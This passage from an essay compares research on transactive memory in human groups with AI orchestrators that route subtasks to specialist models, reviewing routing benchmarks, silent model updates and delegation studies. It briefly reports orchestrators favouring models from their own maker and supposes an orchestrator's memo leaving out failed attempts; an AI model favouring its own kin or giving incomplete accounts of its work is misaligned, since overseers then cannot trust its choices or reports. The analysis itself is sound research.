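A group can also have all the knowledge it needs and fail to bring it up. Stasser and Titus showed this in 1985 with what psychologists now call a hidden profile, in which the facts everyone knows favour a worse option but the full set favours a better one. Groups of four students chose among three candidates for student president. When every member read all the information, more than four-fifths of the groups picked the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers split up many of that candidate's good points so that only one member read each. Those groups still had all the information between them, but fewer than a quarter chose the best candidate.

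Many later experiments have found the same pattern. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups also mentioned far more of the facts that everyone knew than of the facts that only some members knew.

Part of the explanation is simple probability. In a model that Stasser and Titus proposed in 1987, each member who knows a fact has some chance p of mentioning it. If n members know it, the chance that it comes up at all is

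1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.3, a fact that one member knows comes up 30% of the time, compared with about 76% for a fact that all four know. The discussion therefore concentrates on common knowledge even if nobody is shy, biased or secretive. People in real organisations may also have reasons to keep quiet. In the University of Kansas' *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively* (2022), Nate Meikle, who studies group decisions, observes that he might want to please his boss more than he wants the right answer.

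A similar calculation can show that a group is wasting knowledge even when it outperforms its members. If three people each independently recall half of a list, about 88% of the items will be known to at least one of them (1 − 0.5³). A group that recalls 70% does much better than any member alone, but it has failed to use a good deal of what they know. *Do interacting groups perform better* reanalyzes several memory studies using a related model from 1955. The groups had remembered more than individuals but had failed to pool what their members knew. The paper gives this as a reason to distrust claims that a group "knows" everything its members know.

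Groups should do better when members know who knows what, since they can then ask for information that only one person has. In a murder-mystery experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum (1995), groups discussed more of the unshared clues when everyone had heard at the start who knew most about which suspect. Familiarity can also help. *Group composition and decision making* reports that, on a similar mystery, groups that included people who knew one another did best when some members had clues that the others lacked, though groups of strangers did best when all the members had the same evidence.

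A member can notice that she hasn't mentioned something, but not what the others have left out. The discussion may feel thorough to her because people keep confirming facts she already knew. The experimenters could see what was left out because they had handed out the clues. Someone outside a real group could do something similar by collecting each member's notes before the meeting and comparing them with the minutes.

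### Mistaking access for knowledge

After searching online for ten minutes, the head of purchasing may feel that she understands Brazilian withholding tax quite well. If so, the directory entry she keeps for her own knowledge may be wrong.

In nine experiments, Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found that searching online for explanations made people overestimate their own knowledge. People who had searched rated their ability to explain unrelated things more highly than people who hadn't. In eight experiments, Ward (2021) found that people who used Google to answer general-knowledge questions became more confident in their own memory and overestimated how well they would do on a later test without the internet.

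Sparrow, Liu and Wegner connected the internet with transactive memory in 2011. In one of their four experiments, people who read trivia statements remembered fewer if they believed a computer had saved the statements. Telling people to remember them made no significant difference. In another, people were more likely to remember which folder held a statement than the statement itself. A third experiment was meant to show that hard questions make people think of computers. After trying to answer some, participants were slower to name the colour of computer-related words.

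The colour-naming result has not replicated. It was one of the failures when Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. Another attempt in 2020, which followed the original researchers' suggestions, found no conclusive evidence for it either. Schooler and Storm did reproduce the finding about saved information, but only with people who had already learned that the computer would keep what they saved. This makes sense, because people have no reason to rely on storage that might lose things. In 2024, Gong and Yang combined 35 studies and found support for a broader link between frequent searching and changes in how people remember information.

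Relying on a record is also risky because the record can be altered without people noticing. When Risko and colleagues secretly changed information that participants had stored outside their own memory, the participants often failed to notice and then remembered the false version as if it were their own.

The head of purchasing can't easily detect this kind of mistake from how sure she feels, since searching seems to raise her confidence whether or not she has learned anything. She could close the browser and try to explain the rule to Owen, but if she feels that she understands it, she has little reason to try. An outside examiner can take away the computer and ask her to explain it. To find out whether she would notice an altered record, the examiner would have to plant an error in one.

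### When groups do recognise their experts

Groups do have some ability to find expertise. Bottger's groups gave more real influence to members who knew more, even if they misjudged who had that influence. In an experiment by Bonner, Soderberg and colleagues (2022), 360 people made estimates alone and then in face-to-face groups. The groups leaned towards the preferences of a member who they thought had relevant experience. This helps when they are right about the experience and it has made that person better at the task.

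Feedback on results helps groups recognise their most accurate members. In *Helping Groups Determine Their Most Accurate Member*, Henry, Strickland and colleagues (1996) had groups make numerical judgements. Groups that learned the correct results were better at identifying their most accurate member than groups that only practised. In *The Influence of Emergent Expertise on Group Decision Processes*, Tajeddin, Safayeni and colleagues (2011) found that performance feedback can lead groups to recognise an expert even when nobody can readily verify the right answer. In that case, though, the group depends on whoever supplies the feedback.

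A group that knows who its expert is may still fail to act on that knowledge. In one experiment in *When Power and Expertise Collide, How Do Groups Decide?* (2024), groups did badly when they received feedback on everyone's performance and their worst member then got the power to decide. Giving the worst member power without the feedback did not have the same effect. In further experiments, people who knew that power and performance were mismatched considered the arrangement less fair and expected less success, which may explain the result.

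*Expertise in Group Problem-Solving* (Bonner, 2000) lists six conditions for recognising expertise. Three concern the task. People must be able to show that an answer is right, the task must be difficult enough, and performance on it must be consistent. The other three concern the situation. Members need roughly equal status, information that shows who is good at the task, and some experience with the task and with one another.

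Marta's case meets few of these conditions. Withholding tax is difficult, but nobody else at the firm can show whether her calculation is right, and her colleagues have seen her handle only one foreign licence. If the head of purchasing is senior to her, Marta may hesitate to say that Brazil is outside her experience. The first useful feedback might come in a letter from the tax office several years after the firm signed the contract.

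## Does an AI orchestrator have a transactive memory?

Suppose the head of purchasing takes the Brazilian contract to the orchestrator instead of to Marta and Owen. The translator, the clause extractor and the tax calculator can do different things, and the orchestrator has to match each question to one of them. This looks a lot like a transactive memory system, and each part has some counterpart:

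| | In the office | In the orchestrator's system |
|---|---|---|
| Divided knowledge | Marta knows tax, Owen knows contract law | One model translates well, another writes and runs tax calculations |
| Directory | Everyone has one | The orchestrator has one; specialists usually have none |
| Directory updating | People notice whose answers turn out well | The orchestrator sees results during the task; a program may store them |
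| Information allocation | News about tax goes to Marta, who remembers it | The fee clause goes to the tax specialist, which normally keeps nothing afterwards |
| Retrieval coordination | The head of purchasing asks Marta, who may send her to Owen | The orchestrator writes an instruction and gets back a final message |

Marta gets better at tax by answering questions about it, but doing tax calculations doesn't retrain a specialist model. Its thousandth calculation will be no better than its first unless someone trains it further or gives it notes from earlier jobs.

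### Where the entries come from

An orchestrator learns some of its directory during training, from text about other models, but that part can't cover a translator released last month. It also relies on names, so a specialist called "legal-translator-pro" will probably be given a contract to translate, much as a stranger with "tax" in her job title gets the tax questions. Developers' written descriptions establish which specialist is responsible for a subject, but not whether it is good at it. Past results are better evidence of that, but the orchestrator has them only if a program has kept them and puts them in its context.

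Within one task, the orchestrator can correct its record of what a specialist can do. If a translation model returns half a contract and an error message, the orchestrator can send the next attempt to another model. The correction is normally lost with the context when the task ends.

Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 knowledge workers for *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* and found a similar pattern between people and AI assistants. The workers had learned what the assistant was good at, but the assistant kept what it learned about their expertise only until the conversation ended. "As soon as I go to a different chat, it's lost again," one of them said. Meske and colleagues conclude that such assistants have no lasting record of who knows what. Interviews with 14 regular users can't show how common the problem is. A file of notes could fix much of it, but somebody would have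 to decide what to include.

### Where the comparison breaks

An orchestrator's directory is mostly one-way. The tax specialist can't suggest asking Owen what *valor líquido* means, because it has no directory that lists him. It also can't exchange information with the translator the way Marta could with Owen. Only the orchestrator receives both specialists' messages, so it has to notice that one affects the other.

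Research on transactive memory, in which team members consult one another, distinguishes it from external memory, such as a notebook or a database, which people only look things up in. By that standard, most specialist models, though very capable, are closer to external memory than to colleagues. Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025), in *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents*, argue that the boundary isn't fixed. They studied health-coaching software, including a program that coordinated asthma patients aged 10 to 15, their parents and medical staff, and handled over 99% of the conversations with the children by itself. People treated an agent as part of the team's transactive memory when it was good enough for the complexity of the task, and as an external aid otherwise. But this finding concerns how people regard an agent, and being regarded as part of the team's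 memory doesn't give a specialist model a record of which agent knows what.

A provider can also replace a specialist without changing its name. When Jonas took over Marta's desk, everyone could see that she had been replaced. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that the name *deepseek-chat* stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. DeepSeek listed these releases publicly, but an orchestrator that selects by name has no reason to read the list. All nine providers they examined offer dated or numbered versions, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. None lets outsiders verify that the model it serves is the one in its published evaluations.

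Even a dated name isn't a full guarantee. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that the configuration behind such a name can drift while the provider still considers it the same model. To look for changes of every kind, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model). They recorded the log probabilities that each model gave to possible next tokens, and compared one period with the next using

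S = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens. A sudden jump in S suggests that something has changed. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, which works out at about one per endpoint every 14 months. No provider confirmed a particular change, although one said that it makes changes regularly. The method also can't tell whether a change made the model worse at translating contracts.

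Substitution can also be partial. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, no single reply will reveal it. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for partial substitution that uses only the returned text, needs 200 requests and costs less than $0.16. The test detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

These checks are much easier to run on a specialist model than on a member of a human group, because the model will answer as many questions as it is sent. If Jonas gets nine out of ten test questions right, his true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. If a model gets 900 out of 1,000 right, the range is about 88% to 92%. The model also won't get bored or offended, and it won't learn from earlier questions if each one starts a fresh context.

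Marking the answers is the hard part. A firm that can't read Portuguese, for example, won't have correct translations of every fee clause in a thousand Brazilian contracts to mark against. Provider contracts may also hinder testing, since six of the nine in *Silent Updates* have terms that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. The result holds only for the model tested, so a sensible directory entry would include the exact version and the date.

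### Systems that build a directory on purpose

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?*, built LLMA-Mem, which gives a team of agents a memory that lasts from one task to the next. It records past tasks, distils them into reusable procedures, and keeps what they call transactive memory, which consists of agent profiles and team patterns. A profile lists an agent's specialisms, its estimated proficiency at each type of task, its history of working with other agents, and its overall success rate:

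success rate = successes / total tasks.

A team pattern records which types of task suit a particular combination of agents. The system uses the pattern to divide a task and assign roles, and updates it afterwards.

Wu and colleagues ran teams based on four models through 100 tasks each in coding, research and databases. Compared with no memory, LLMA-Mem raised the average score over the whole sequence in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and subject, by 0.3 to 5.9 points. But they didn't test LLMA-Mem with only the profiles and team patterns switched off, so the stored procedures may account for the entire gain. Each team also ran on a single model, so its agents differed in role and experience, but a directory couldn't have pointed to an agent with a better model.

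The success rate is also a rather crude entry. In coding and research, a task counted as a success if the team's combined score reached 60%, so a poor translator on a strong team would apparently earn a good record. A lifetime average also changes slowly when a specialist's performance changes. Suppose a specialist has succeeded at 90 of 100 tasks and its provider then swaps in a model that succeeds half the time. After another 20 tasks, the recorded rate will still be about 83%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess whether the memories become outdated.

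CoThinker, the system in Shang, Liu and colleagues' *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (2025), stores less about each agent. Several agents work on the same problem in different "thinking styles". After each round, the system updates a shared summary of what they agree on, what is unresolved and which agents seem to have relevant expertise. Agents read this summary and a few selected messages instead of every agent's full output.

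Removing the summary lowered Qwen3's score on a set of maths problems from 81.9 to 76.4, but raised GPT-5 Nano's from 56.0 to 62.4 and GPT-OSS's from 57.2 to 58.4. Shang and colleagues found that the GPT models often refused to give intermediate reasoning, which left little material for the summary. This might explain why the summary didn't help them, but it's less clear why it lowered their scores. We can't tell whether the cues about expertise made any difference, because the test removed the whole summary at once.

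*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the name differently, for a shared library of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of how agents completed earlier tasks. An agent can search the library for a situation like its own and retrieve the next five steps that another agent took. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, this raised the average success rate from 47% to 55%, and to 64% with a trained ranking step. The library is useful, but it is an external memory of past work rather than a directory of which agent handled what.

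The ranking step contains a small piece of a directory, since it can use the benchmark scores of the agent that produced each record. Yet agents benefited from the records of weaker agents as well as stronger ones, so consulting only the strongest would have discarded useful material. The producer's relative strength had no significant relation to the size of the benefit. In ALFWorld, 31 of the 34 producers had contributed only 1.4% of the library but supplied nearly a third of the records that agents retrieved.

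### The overseer has a directory too

The head of purchasing decides which tasks to hand over and which answers to check based on her own beliefs about what the system can do. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied such beliefs in 240 people who used a simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with different accuracy on each task. When people's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Their beliefs about its accuracy were also the main influence on whether they accepted its answers.

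Within a task, people changed their estimates only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. Suppose the head of purchasing thinks each tax figure has an 80% chance of being right, as if she had already seen ten checked and eight were right. She then has ten checked, and only four are right. Her estimate should fall to 12/20, or 60%, but if she moves half as far, it will fall only to 70%.

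Her directory may have a single entry, "the assistant is good with contracts", while the orchestrator's has one for each specialist. If so, a fluent translation could make her trust the tax figure more, even though a different model calculated it.

The two directories can disagree for a long time. If the tax office rejects the calculation, she learns that the tax specialist was wrong, but the orchestrator will keep using that specialist unless somebody edits its description or removes it. Conversely, the orchestrator may have needed three attempts to get a complete translation, and the memo may leave this out. To find these disagreements, she could write down which specialist she thinks did each part and how much she trusts it, then compare her list with the trace and the descriptions the orchestrator used.

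Questionnaires cover only the human's side. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a questionnaire by Akgun and Toker that measures people's sense of specialisation, credibility and coordination with an AI system, and the system's perceived ability to think and remember.

### What the research on human groups predicts

If orchestrators are enough like human groups, they are likely to rely too much on reputation, because without past results they have little else to go on, and so to send too much work to famous models and to specialists with impressive descriptions. An experimenter could test this by swapping two specialists' names and descriptions and checking whether the orchestrator assigns work by label or by ability.

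Directory entries will probably also go out of date. Sundaresan attributes this to workload in human organisations. Workload wouldn't stop a program from updating a file, but the program needs a result to record, and for the contract memo that could take years. To test for outdated entries, one could put a worse model behind a familiar name and count how many tasks it receives before the orchestrator sends them elsewhere.

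Research on people who each assume that someone else has the knowledge suggests that an orchestrator will send some subtasks to specialists that can't do them. Because an orchestrator assigns work explicitly, it is less likely to leave a subtask with nobody responsible. The greater danger is that when no specialist has what a subtask needs, such as current Brazilian tax rates, the orchestrator will pick the one whose name looks most suitable. A fair test would therefore include subtasks that no available specialist can do, and check whether the orchestrator reports the gap.

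Finally, other answers are likely to dilute the expert's, much as human groups tend to overlook what only one member knows. Suppose one specialist correctly reads *valor líquido* as net of tax and calculates a cost of €117,647, while two others read it as net of discounts and get €100,000. A majority vote would choose the wrong figure, even if the directory lists the first specialist as the best at Portuguese. Averaging the three would give about €105,882, which is wrong on either reading.

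## How well do orchestrators choose the right specialist?

To judge whether an orchestrator gave the Brazilian contract to the right translator, someone has to know how well every available model translates. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested the candidates first. It ran each of 11 models from seven makers on a fifth of the tasks in three existing test suites and recorded the model's success rate on seven skills, such as finding information, calculating and handling long documents. Each model then served as orchestrator on the remaining tasks, with the other ten available as specialists.

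One suite is GAIA, the set of research questions that Ruan and colleagues also used. In the second, τ-bench, an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer and must follow the company's rules. The third, part of the BFCL benchmark, tests whether a model calls software functions correctly over several turns. The orchestrator could do the work itself or delegate up to ten times per task, and the specialist saw only the instruction it was sent. Testing 11 orchestrators on 425 tasks under five conditions produced 23,375 results.

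In one condition, the orchestrator had only the specialists' names. In the other four, it could also look up capability profiles, which describe what each model does well and badly. Three of those four also put a short version of every profile in the orchestrator's prompt. These three differed in the source of the profiles: public material such as makers' claims and leaderboards, pass rates from the trial tasks, or summaries that two outside AI models wrote after reading the trial runs. In the fourth, the orchestrator could look up the pass-rate profiles but had no short versions in its prompt.

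Routing fidelity is the share of delegations that go to one of the best-performing models for the skill the subtask needs. The main results use a strict version, which counts only delegations to the top-ranked specialist. A program infers the skill from what the orchestrator was doing before it delegated, ranks the specialists by their trial pass rates on that skill, and checks whether the orchestrator chose the top-ranked one.

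| What the orchestrator had | Delegations scored | To the top specialist | Routing fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 339 | 48 | 14.2% |
| Public-source profiles, preloaded | 227 | 17 | 7.5% |
| Pass-rate profiles, preloaded | 250 | 52 | 20.8% |
| AI-written profiles, preloaded | 233 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Pass-rate profiles, look-up only | 122 | 36 | 29.5% |

Choosing at random among ten specialists would give about 10%, so names alone helped only a little, and the profiles based on public claims didn't help at all. Access to pass rates doubled fidelity. But delegations to the top specialist fell from 48 to 36, while delegations to other specialists fell from 291 to 86, so the orchestrators improved mainly by making fewer bad delegations. Part of this may be due to the prompt, which in every condition with profiles also advised orchestrators to delegate only when a specialist was materially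 better or had an ability they lacked.

Gao and colleagues recommend letting orchestrators look up profiles instead of preloading them. They suggest that a list in the prompt encourages an orchestrator to match names without reading the profiles properly. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. For the same pass-rate profiles, a gap as large as the one between 20.8% and 29.5% would occur by chance about one time in fourteen, even if every delegation were independent. The delegations were not independent, because a few orchestrators made a large share of them.

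The 29.5% score is also strikingly low. The pass-rate profiles contain the figures that determine which choice counts as best, so an orchestrator that looked them all up and followed them could have scored close to 100%. But an orchestrator could have good reasons not to follow them. Orchestrators were also told that cost matters, and choosing a cheaper specialist that is nearly as good still counts as a mistake.

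The scores also cover a narrow range of work. The average delegation rates imply more than 900 delegations in the names-only condition, but only 339 have a score, presumably because the program couldn't assign a skill to the rest. In the four conditions with profiles, 688 of the 832 scored delegations concern one skill, calling tools in the correct format, and only 19 concern calculation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an orchestrator can find a good tax calculator.

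Choosing is easier when specialists have clearly different jobs. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues at IBM (2026) had a model assign 351 requests to four agents using their agent cards. It chose correctly 94.3% of the time, but 289 of the requests belonged to the same agent, so sending everything there would have scored 82%. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it gives each agent equal weight however many requests it should get. The model's macro-F1 was 0.827, against 0.23 for always choosing the most common agent, so it could tell the jobs apart. But deciding which agent is responsible for a kind of request is easier than deciding which of several similar models would handle it best.

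### Nine out of eleven

In DecisionBench's pass-rate profile, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 9 of 11 trial tasks that involved following a company's policy (82%), ranking second out of ten models. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 48% to 98%. A model that succeeds 48% of the time would get nine or more right in 2.5% of such trials, and one that succeeds 98% of the time would get nine or fewer right about as rarely.

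Rankings based on such numbers are unreliable. Suppose one specialist's true success rate is 80% and another's is 70%, and each tries eleven tasks. The worse specialist will score higher about 21% of the time, and the two will tie another 17% of the time. Routing fidelity is measured against these rankings, so choosing the specialist that is actually better can count as an error. Most skills had more than eleven trials, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

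A profile can also mislead when its numbers are right. Opus 4.7 passed 12 of 22 tasks with long inputs (55%), its lowest rate for any skill, so its profile lists long inputs first among its weaknesses. Yet it ranked second of the eight models with a record on that skill. An orchestrator with a long contract to assign might therefore avoid Opus and choose a model that is worse at long documents. This error, called misattributed competence, comes from comparing a model's skills with one another when the orchestrator needs to compare models on the same skill.

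The directory has no multi-step reasoning entry for Opus because Opus usually finished the trial tasks in too few steps for the program to apply that label.

### Models from the same maker

Several orchestrators favoured specialists from their own maker. If a maker has k models in a pool of N, an orchestrator from that maker choosing at random would pick a sibling

(k − 1) / (N − 1)

of the time. Four makers had two models each in the pool of 11, so for them the expected share is 10%. GPT-5.5 sent 36.5% of its delegations to GPT-5.4, or 3.65 times the share expected by chance. The ratio was about 1.5 for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and 1.85 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anthropic's models showed no such preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose its sibling less often than chance.

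The DeepSeek V4 Pro figure is based on five delegations out of 27, and random choice would produce at least that many about one time in eight. The figures for the two Flash models are much more reliable because each is based on 594 delegations. But a model can prefer a sibling without being biased. Gemini 3 Flash's sibling was Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the pool on GAIA, so choosing it often may have been good judgement. This would also explain why 3.1 Pro rarely chose Flash. The explanation fits GPT-5.5 less well, because its sibling belonged to a lower tier. Swapping the models' names would help to distinguish bias from good judgement.

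### Does a better choice improve the work?

The quality of the finished tasks barely changed across the five conditions. On GAIA, for example, the average stayed between 39.3% and 40.8%. Across all three suites combined, no condition with profiles differed significantly from the one with names only.

The choice of specialist may not matter much, perhaps because several are good enough. Alternatively, the orchestrators may have delegated too rarely for their choices to show in the results. With names only, they delegated 0.41 times per task on GAIA, 0.17 times on BFCL and 0.02 times on τ-bench. In the look-up condition, they averaged only about 0.08 delegations per task across the three benchmarks.

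A rough calculation shows what effect to expect. Between those two conditions, fidelity rose by about 15 percentage points. Suppose, generously, that giving a subtask to the best specialist raises the chance of completing the whole task by 30 points. The expected improvement is then

0.08 × 0.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.004,

or 0.4 of a percentage point. The experiment's 95% interval for the actual change runs from −1.4 to +1.7 points, so it could not have detected this. Even if every delegation had gone to the top specialist, the gain would have been only about two points, close to the smallest effect that the experiment could reliably detect. Flat quality is therefore no evidence that the choice is unimportant.

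Results for Gemini 3 Flash, one of the heaviest delegators, suggest that choosing the right specialist may matter. Its GAIA score rose from 40.6% with only specialists' names to 57.1% when it could look up their profiles, while its routing fidelity rose from 11% to 33%. Both figures rose less with preloaded pass rates. However, this was the largest improvement among many combinations of model and suite, each run only once. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on GAIA in all four conditions with profiles.

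Gao and colleagues also estimated how much better the orchestrators could have done. They assumed that each orchestrator handed every task whole to the top-ranked specialist for the task's main skill, and that the specialist succeeded as often as it had in the trials. Average scores would then rise by 27 points on GAIA, 15 on τ-bench and 31 on BFCL.

These figures are optimistic. They assume that delegation loses none of the context the specialist needs and that the new tasks are no harder than the trial tasks. They also exclude the work of planning the delegation and using the result. Finally, choosing the model with the highest of several uncertain pass rates tends to select one that scored above its true rate by luck. If ten models each had a true success rate of 70% and tried eleven tasks, the highest score would on average be about 90%. When the researchers assumed that specialists would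 achieve only 70% of their trial pass rate, the gains shrank to between 6 and 19 points.

Much of the estimated gain also comes from weak orchestrators giving the whole job to a strong model. MiniMax M2.5, for example, would go from 17% to 80% on GAIA. An overseer could get most of that gain by using the strong model from the start. The estimate leaves out the extra gain that might come from using several specialists, rather than one, on a task that needs several skills.

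*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests this choice by making delegation compulsory. The orchestrator may not do any of the work itself and must select a model for each subagent from a pool with written descriptions. The benchmark has 400 problems of eight kinds, including mathematics, finding the cause of a computer failure and writing long surveys. With the same pool, average scores ranged from 25 for the weakest orchestrator to 50 for the strongest, GPT-5.4. The models in the pool scored between 18 and 24 when they worked alone.

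So the orchestrator can matter a lot, but these scores don't isolate its choice of specialist. A good orchestrator may also divide the task better, write clearer instructions or combine the results more carefully. An AI judge scored these stages separately, but its mark for delegation covered both the choice of model and how well the orchestrator defined each role. Orchestrators got their lowest marks overall for combining the results.

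### Deciding whether to delegate

An orchestrator that can also do the work has to decide whether to delegate before it chooses a specialist. Ding and colleagues wrote a plan for each of the 89 workplace tasks that they thought called for delegation, specifying which subagents should do what. They could then count missed delegations on these tasks and unnecessary ones on the rest. They scored how well the subagents an orchestrator used matched the plan with F1, which combines the share of the orchestrator's delegations that were in the plan with the share of the plan that they covered. The table gives five of the eight models they tested.

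| Orchestrator | Failed to delegate when needed | Delegated when not needed | Match with the plan | Successes on delegated tasks, compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% | −26% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% | +3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% | −15% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% | +29% |
| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% | −25% |

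Of the eight orchestrators, GLM-5.3 matched the plan most closely, at just over 50%. However, matching the plan didn't guarantee better work. Kimi K3 missed half its chances to delegate but gained the most from the tasks it did delegate.

Naming specialists encourages orchestrators to use them. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 52.8% of needed delegations when it had general-purpose subagents, but 16.8% when it had six specialised ones, such as a financial analyst and a report writer. However, it also delegated on 57.1% of the tasks that didn't need it, up from 9.0%. An orchestrator offered a "tax specialist" may therefore give it a sum that the orchestrator could do itself.

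They also gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the ideal plan. Its match score rose to 92.5%, but on the tasks it delegated, it succeeded no more often than when it worked alone. On the tasks it solved, it needed about 13% fewer steps but cost more than three times as much. The plans were meant to run work in parallel and keep bulky material out of the main context. They didn't direct subtasks to more capable models, so these results are weak evidence that good delegation matters little.

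Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a simpler test of the decision to delegate. A model sees a teammate's record on earlier questions, then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate. The aim is for the two to get as many questions right as possible.

Suppose the model would get 50 of 100 questions right and the teammate 60. If the model passed on every question, the pair would score 60. If it answered only the 50 it would get right and passed on the rest, the teammate would get about 30 of those right, and the pair would score about 80. A fair test of the model's judgement is therefore whether the pair scores higher than its better member would alone. Among more than a dozen models, released up to August 2025, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed this test, by 5.4 points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones.

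Most models delegated more when the teammate was better, so they took some account of its record. They were worse at judging their own abilities. Several delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some were reluctant to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record, and OpenAI's models showed a bias towards answering in all but one of their tests. In the workplace tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tended to delegate instead. The models are a generation apart, but the prompts also differed, since Ding and colleagues gave their orchestrators delegation rules and examples. An overseer should probably not assume that a model will be equally willing to delegate under a different prompt.

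### The specialist nobody tries

An orchestrator can improve its directory by trying specialists and remembering how they did. This can mean short-term losses, because testing an unfamiliar specialist may mean passing over one that seems better. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, tested whether models accept that trade-off. An agent assigned 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the agent saw only their records so far.

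Over 30 runs with each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5), the agents tended to pick one peer within the first few rounds and stay with it, and often it was the worse one. Choosing the wrong peer is understandable here, since even after 25 questions each, the worse peer would be ahead about one time in five. The agents' mistake was to stop collecting the evidence that could have corrected their choice.

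A classical algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) avoids this by giving less-tested options a bonus. In its standard form, it chooses the peer with the highest value of

success rate so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is how often that peer has had a turn. Suppose that after ten rounds, peer A has succeeded on 6 of 9 questions and peer B has failed its only one. A's value is 0.67 + 0.72, or about 1.4, while B's is 0 + 2.15. The next question goes to B, because a single failure is weak evidence. As B gets more turns, its bonus shrinks and its record counts for more.

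In a larger test, four models discussed difficult science questions and chose which peers to consult. GPT-5 consulted the small model Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. Qwen may have been the best of its three small peers, but three interactions with the others were too few to show that. In another test, ten agents each held a different passage of text, and only some of the passages helped to answer the question. Agents that chose for themselves did worse than agents that chose at random, even though the prompt told them to balance trying new peers with using good ones. The researchers' own method, MACE, which adds a bonus for uncertainty much as UCB does, outperformed both. The models in the main experiments are old by late 2026, and newer ones may explore more. But these results suggest that an overseer who wants new specialists to get a fair trial should have the software assign them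 work, because prompting the orchestrator to try them may not be enough.

### Fixed probe questions

A more direct remedy is to give every model the same short exam. In *Competence-Aware Orchestration for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 48 questions, twelve each in coding, quantitative reasoning, basic arithmetic and general knowledge. Each domain has three questions at each of four difficulty levels. To rank the questions by difficulty, they tested candidate questions on four models of increasing strength and discarded any that a weaker model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

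A model's answers form a grid of ones and zeros, with a row for each domain and the questions running from easy to hard. For a new task, the system estimates how relevant each domain is and combines the rows accordingly:

V′ = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + w₄V₄,

where each V is a row and the weights w add up to 1. If a tax question is 70% quantitative reasoning and 30% general knowledge, those two rows count in that proportion. A trained network uses the result to decide how many roles to activate and which of them should communicate. A model that looks strong enough for the task gets little help, while a weaker one gets a larger team.

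On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, this raised the average accuracy of three stronger models to 90.0%, from 87.2% with G-Designer, an earlier method of designing such teams. It also used 36% fewer tokens. The average for three weaker models rose from 74.1% to 78.7%. The MMLU test has only 153 questions, so some of the individual gains are tiny, and one model's gain amounts to a single question.

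The researchers also tested the exam's contribution on three of the benchmarks. Removing the exam results lowered the average score by 3.0 points and increased token use by 155%. Replacing them with written descriptions of the models lowered the score by 3.1 points and doubled token use. Compared with simply removing the results, adding descriptions therefore saved some tokens but didn't improve accuracy. Written skill information did help Moreland and Myaskovsky's radio builders, but that information came from testing the members.

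The system doesn't choose among specialists, since all the roles on a team run on the same model. Its exam could be used to choose among them, because every candidate answers the same questions, which makes their results directly comparable. But a score on twelve questions per domain is about as uncertain as 9 out of 11, although ranking the questions by difficulty gives somewhat more information. The exam questions also came from the same six benchmarks as the test questions, so the supplier contract would need new exam questions.

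### Learned skill records

*SkillOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that builds its directory from past work. It runs the same task with different agents, and a language model compares a successful run with a failed one and names the skill that made the difference. The system counts each agent's successes and failures on each skill. It splits a skill in two when agents' results on it vary so much that it seems to contain several abilities, and merges skills when the agents' records on them look the same.

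At each step the orchestrator decides what kind of work comes next, such as searching or coding, and identifies the skills it needs. It then chooses the agent with the highest value of

Σ w · α / (α + β) − λ · cost,

where each w is the importance of a skill and λ is again the weight on cost. If both counts start at 1, as is common with this kind of estimate, an agent with 9 successes in 11 tasks scores 10/13, or 77%. An agent that has succeeded on both of its only two tasks scores 3/4, or 75%, instead of a misleading 100%.

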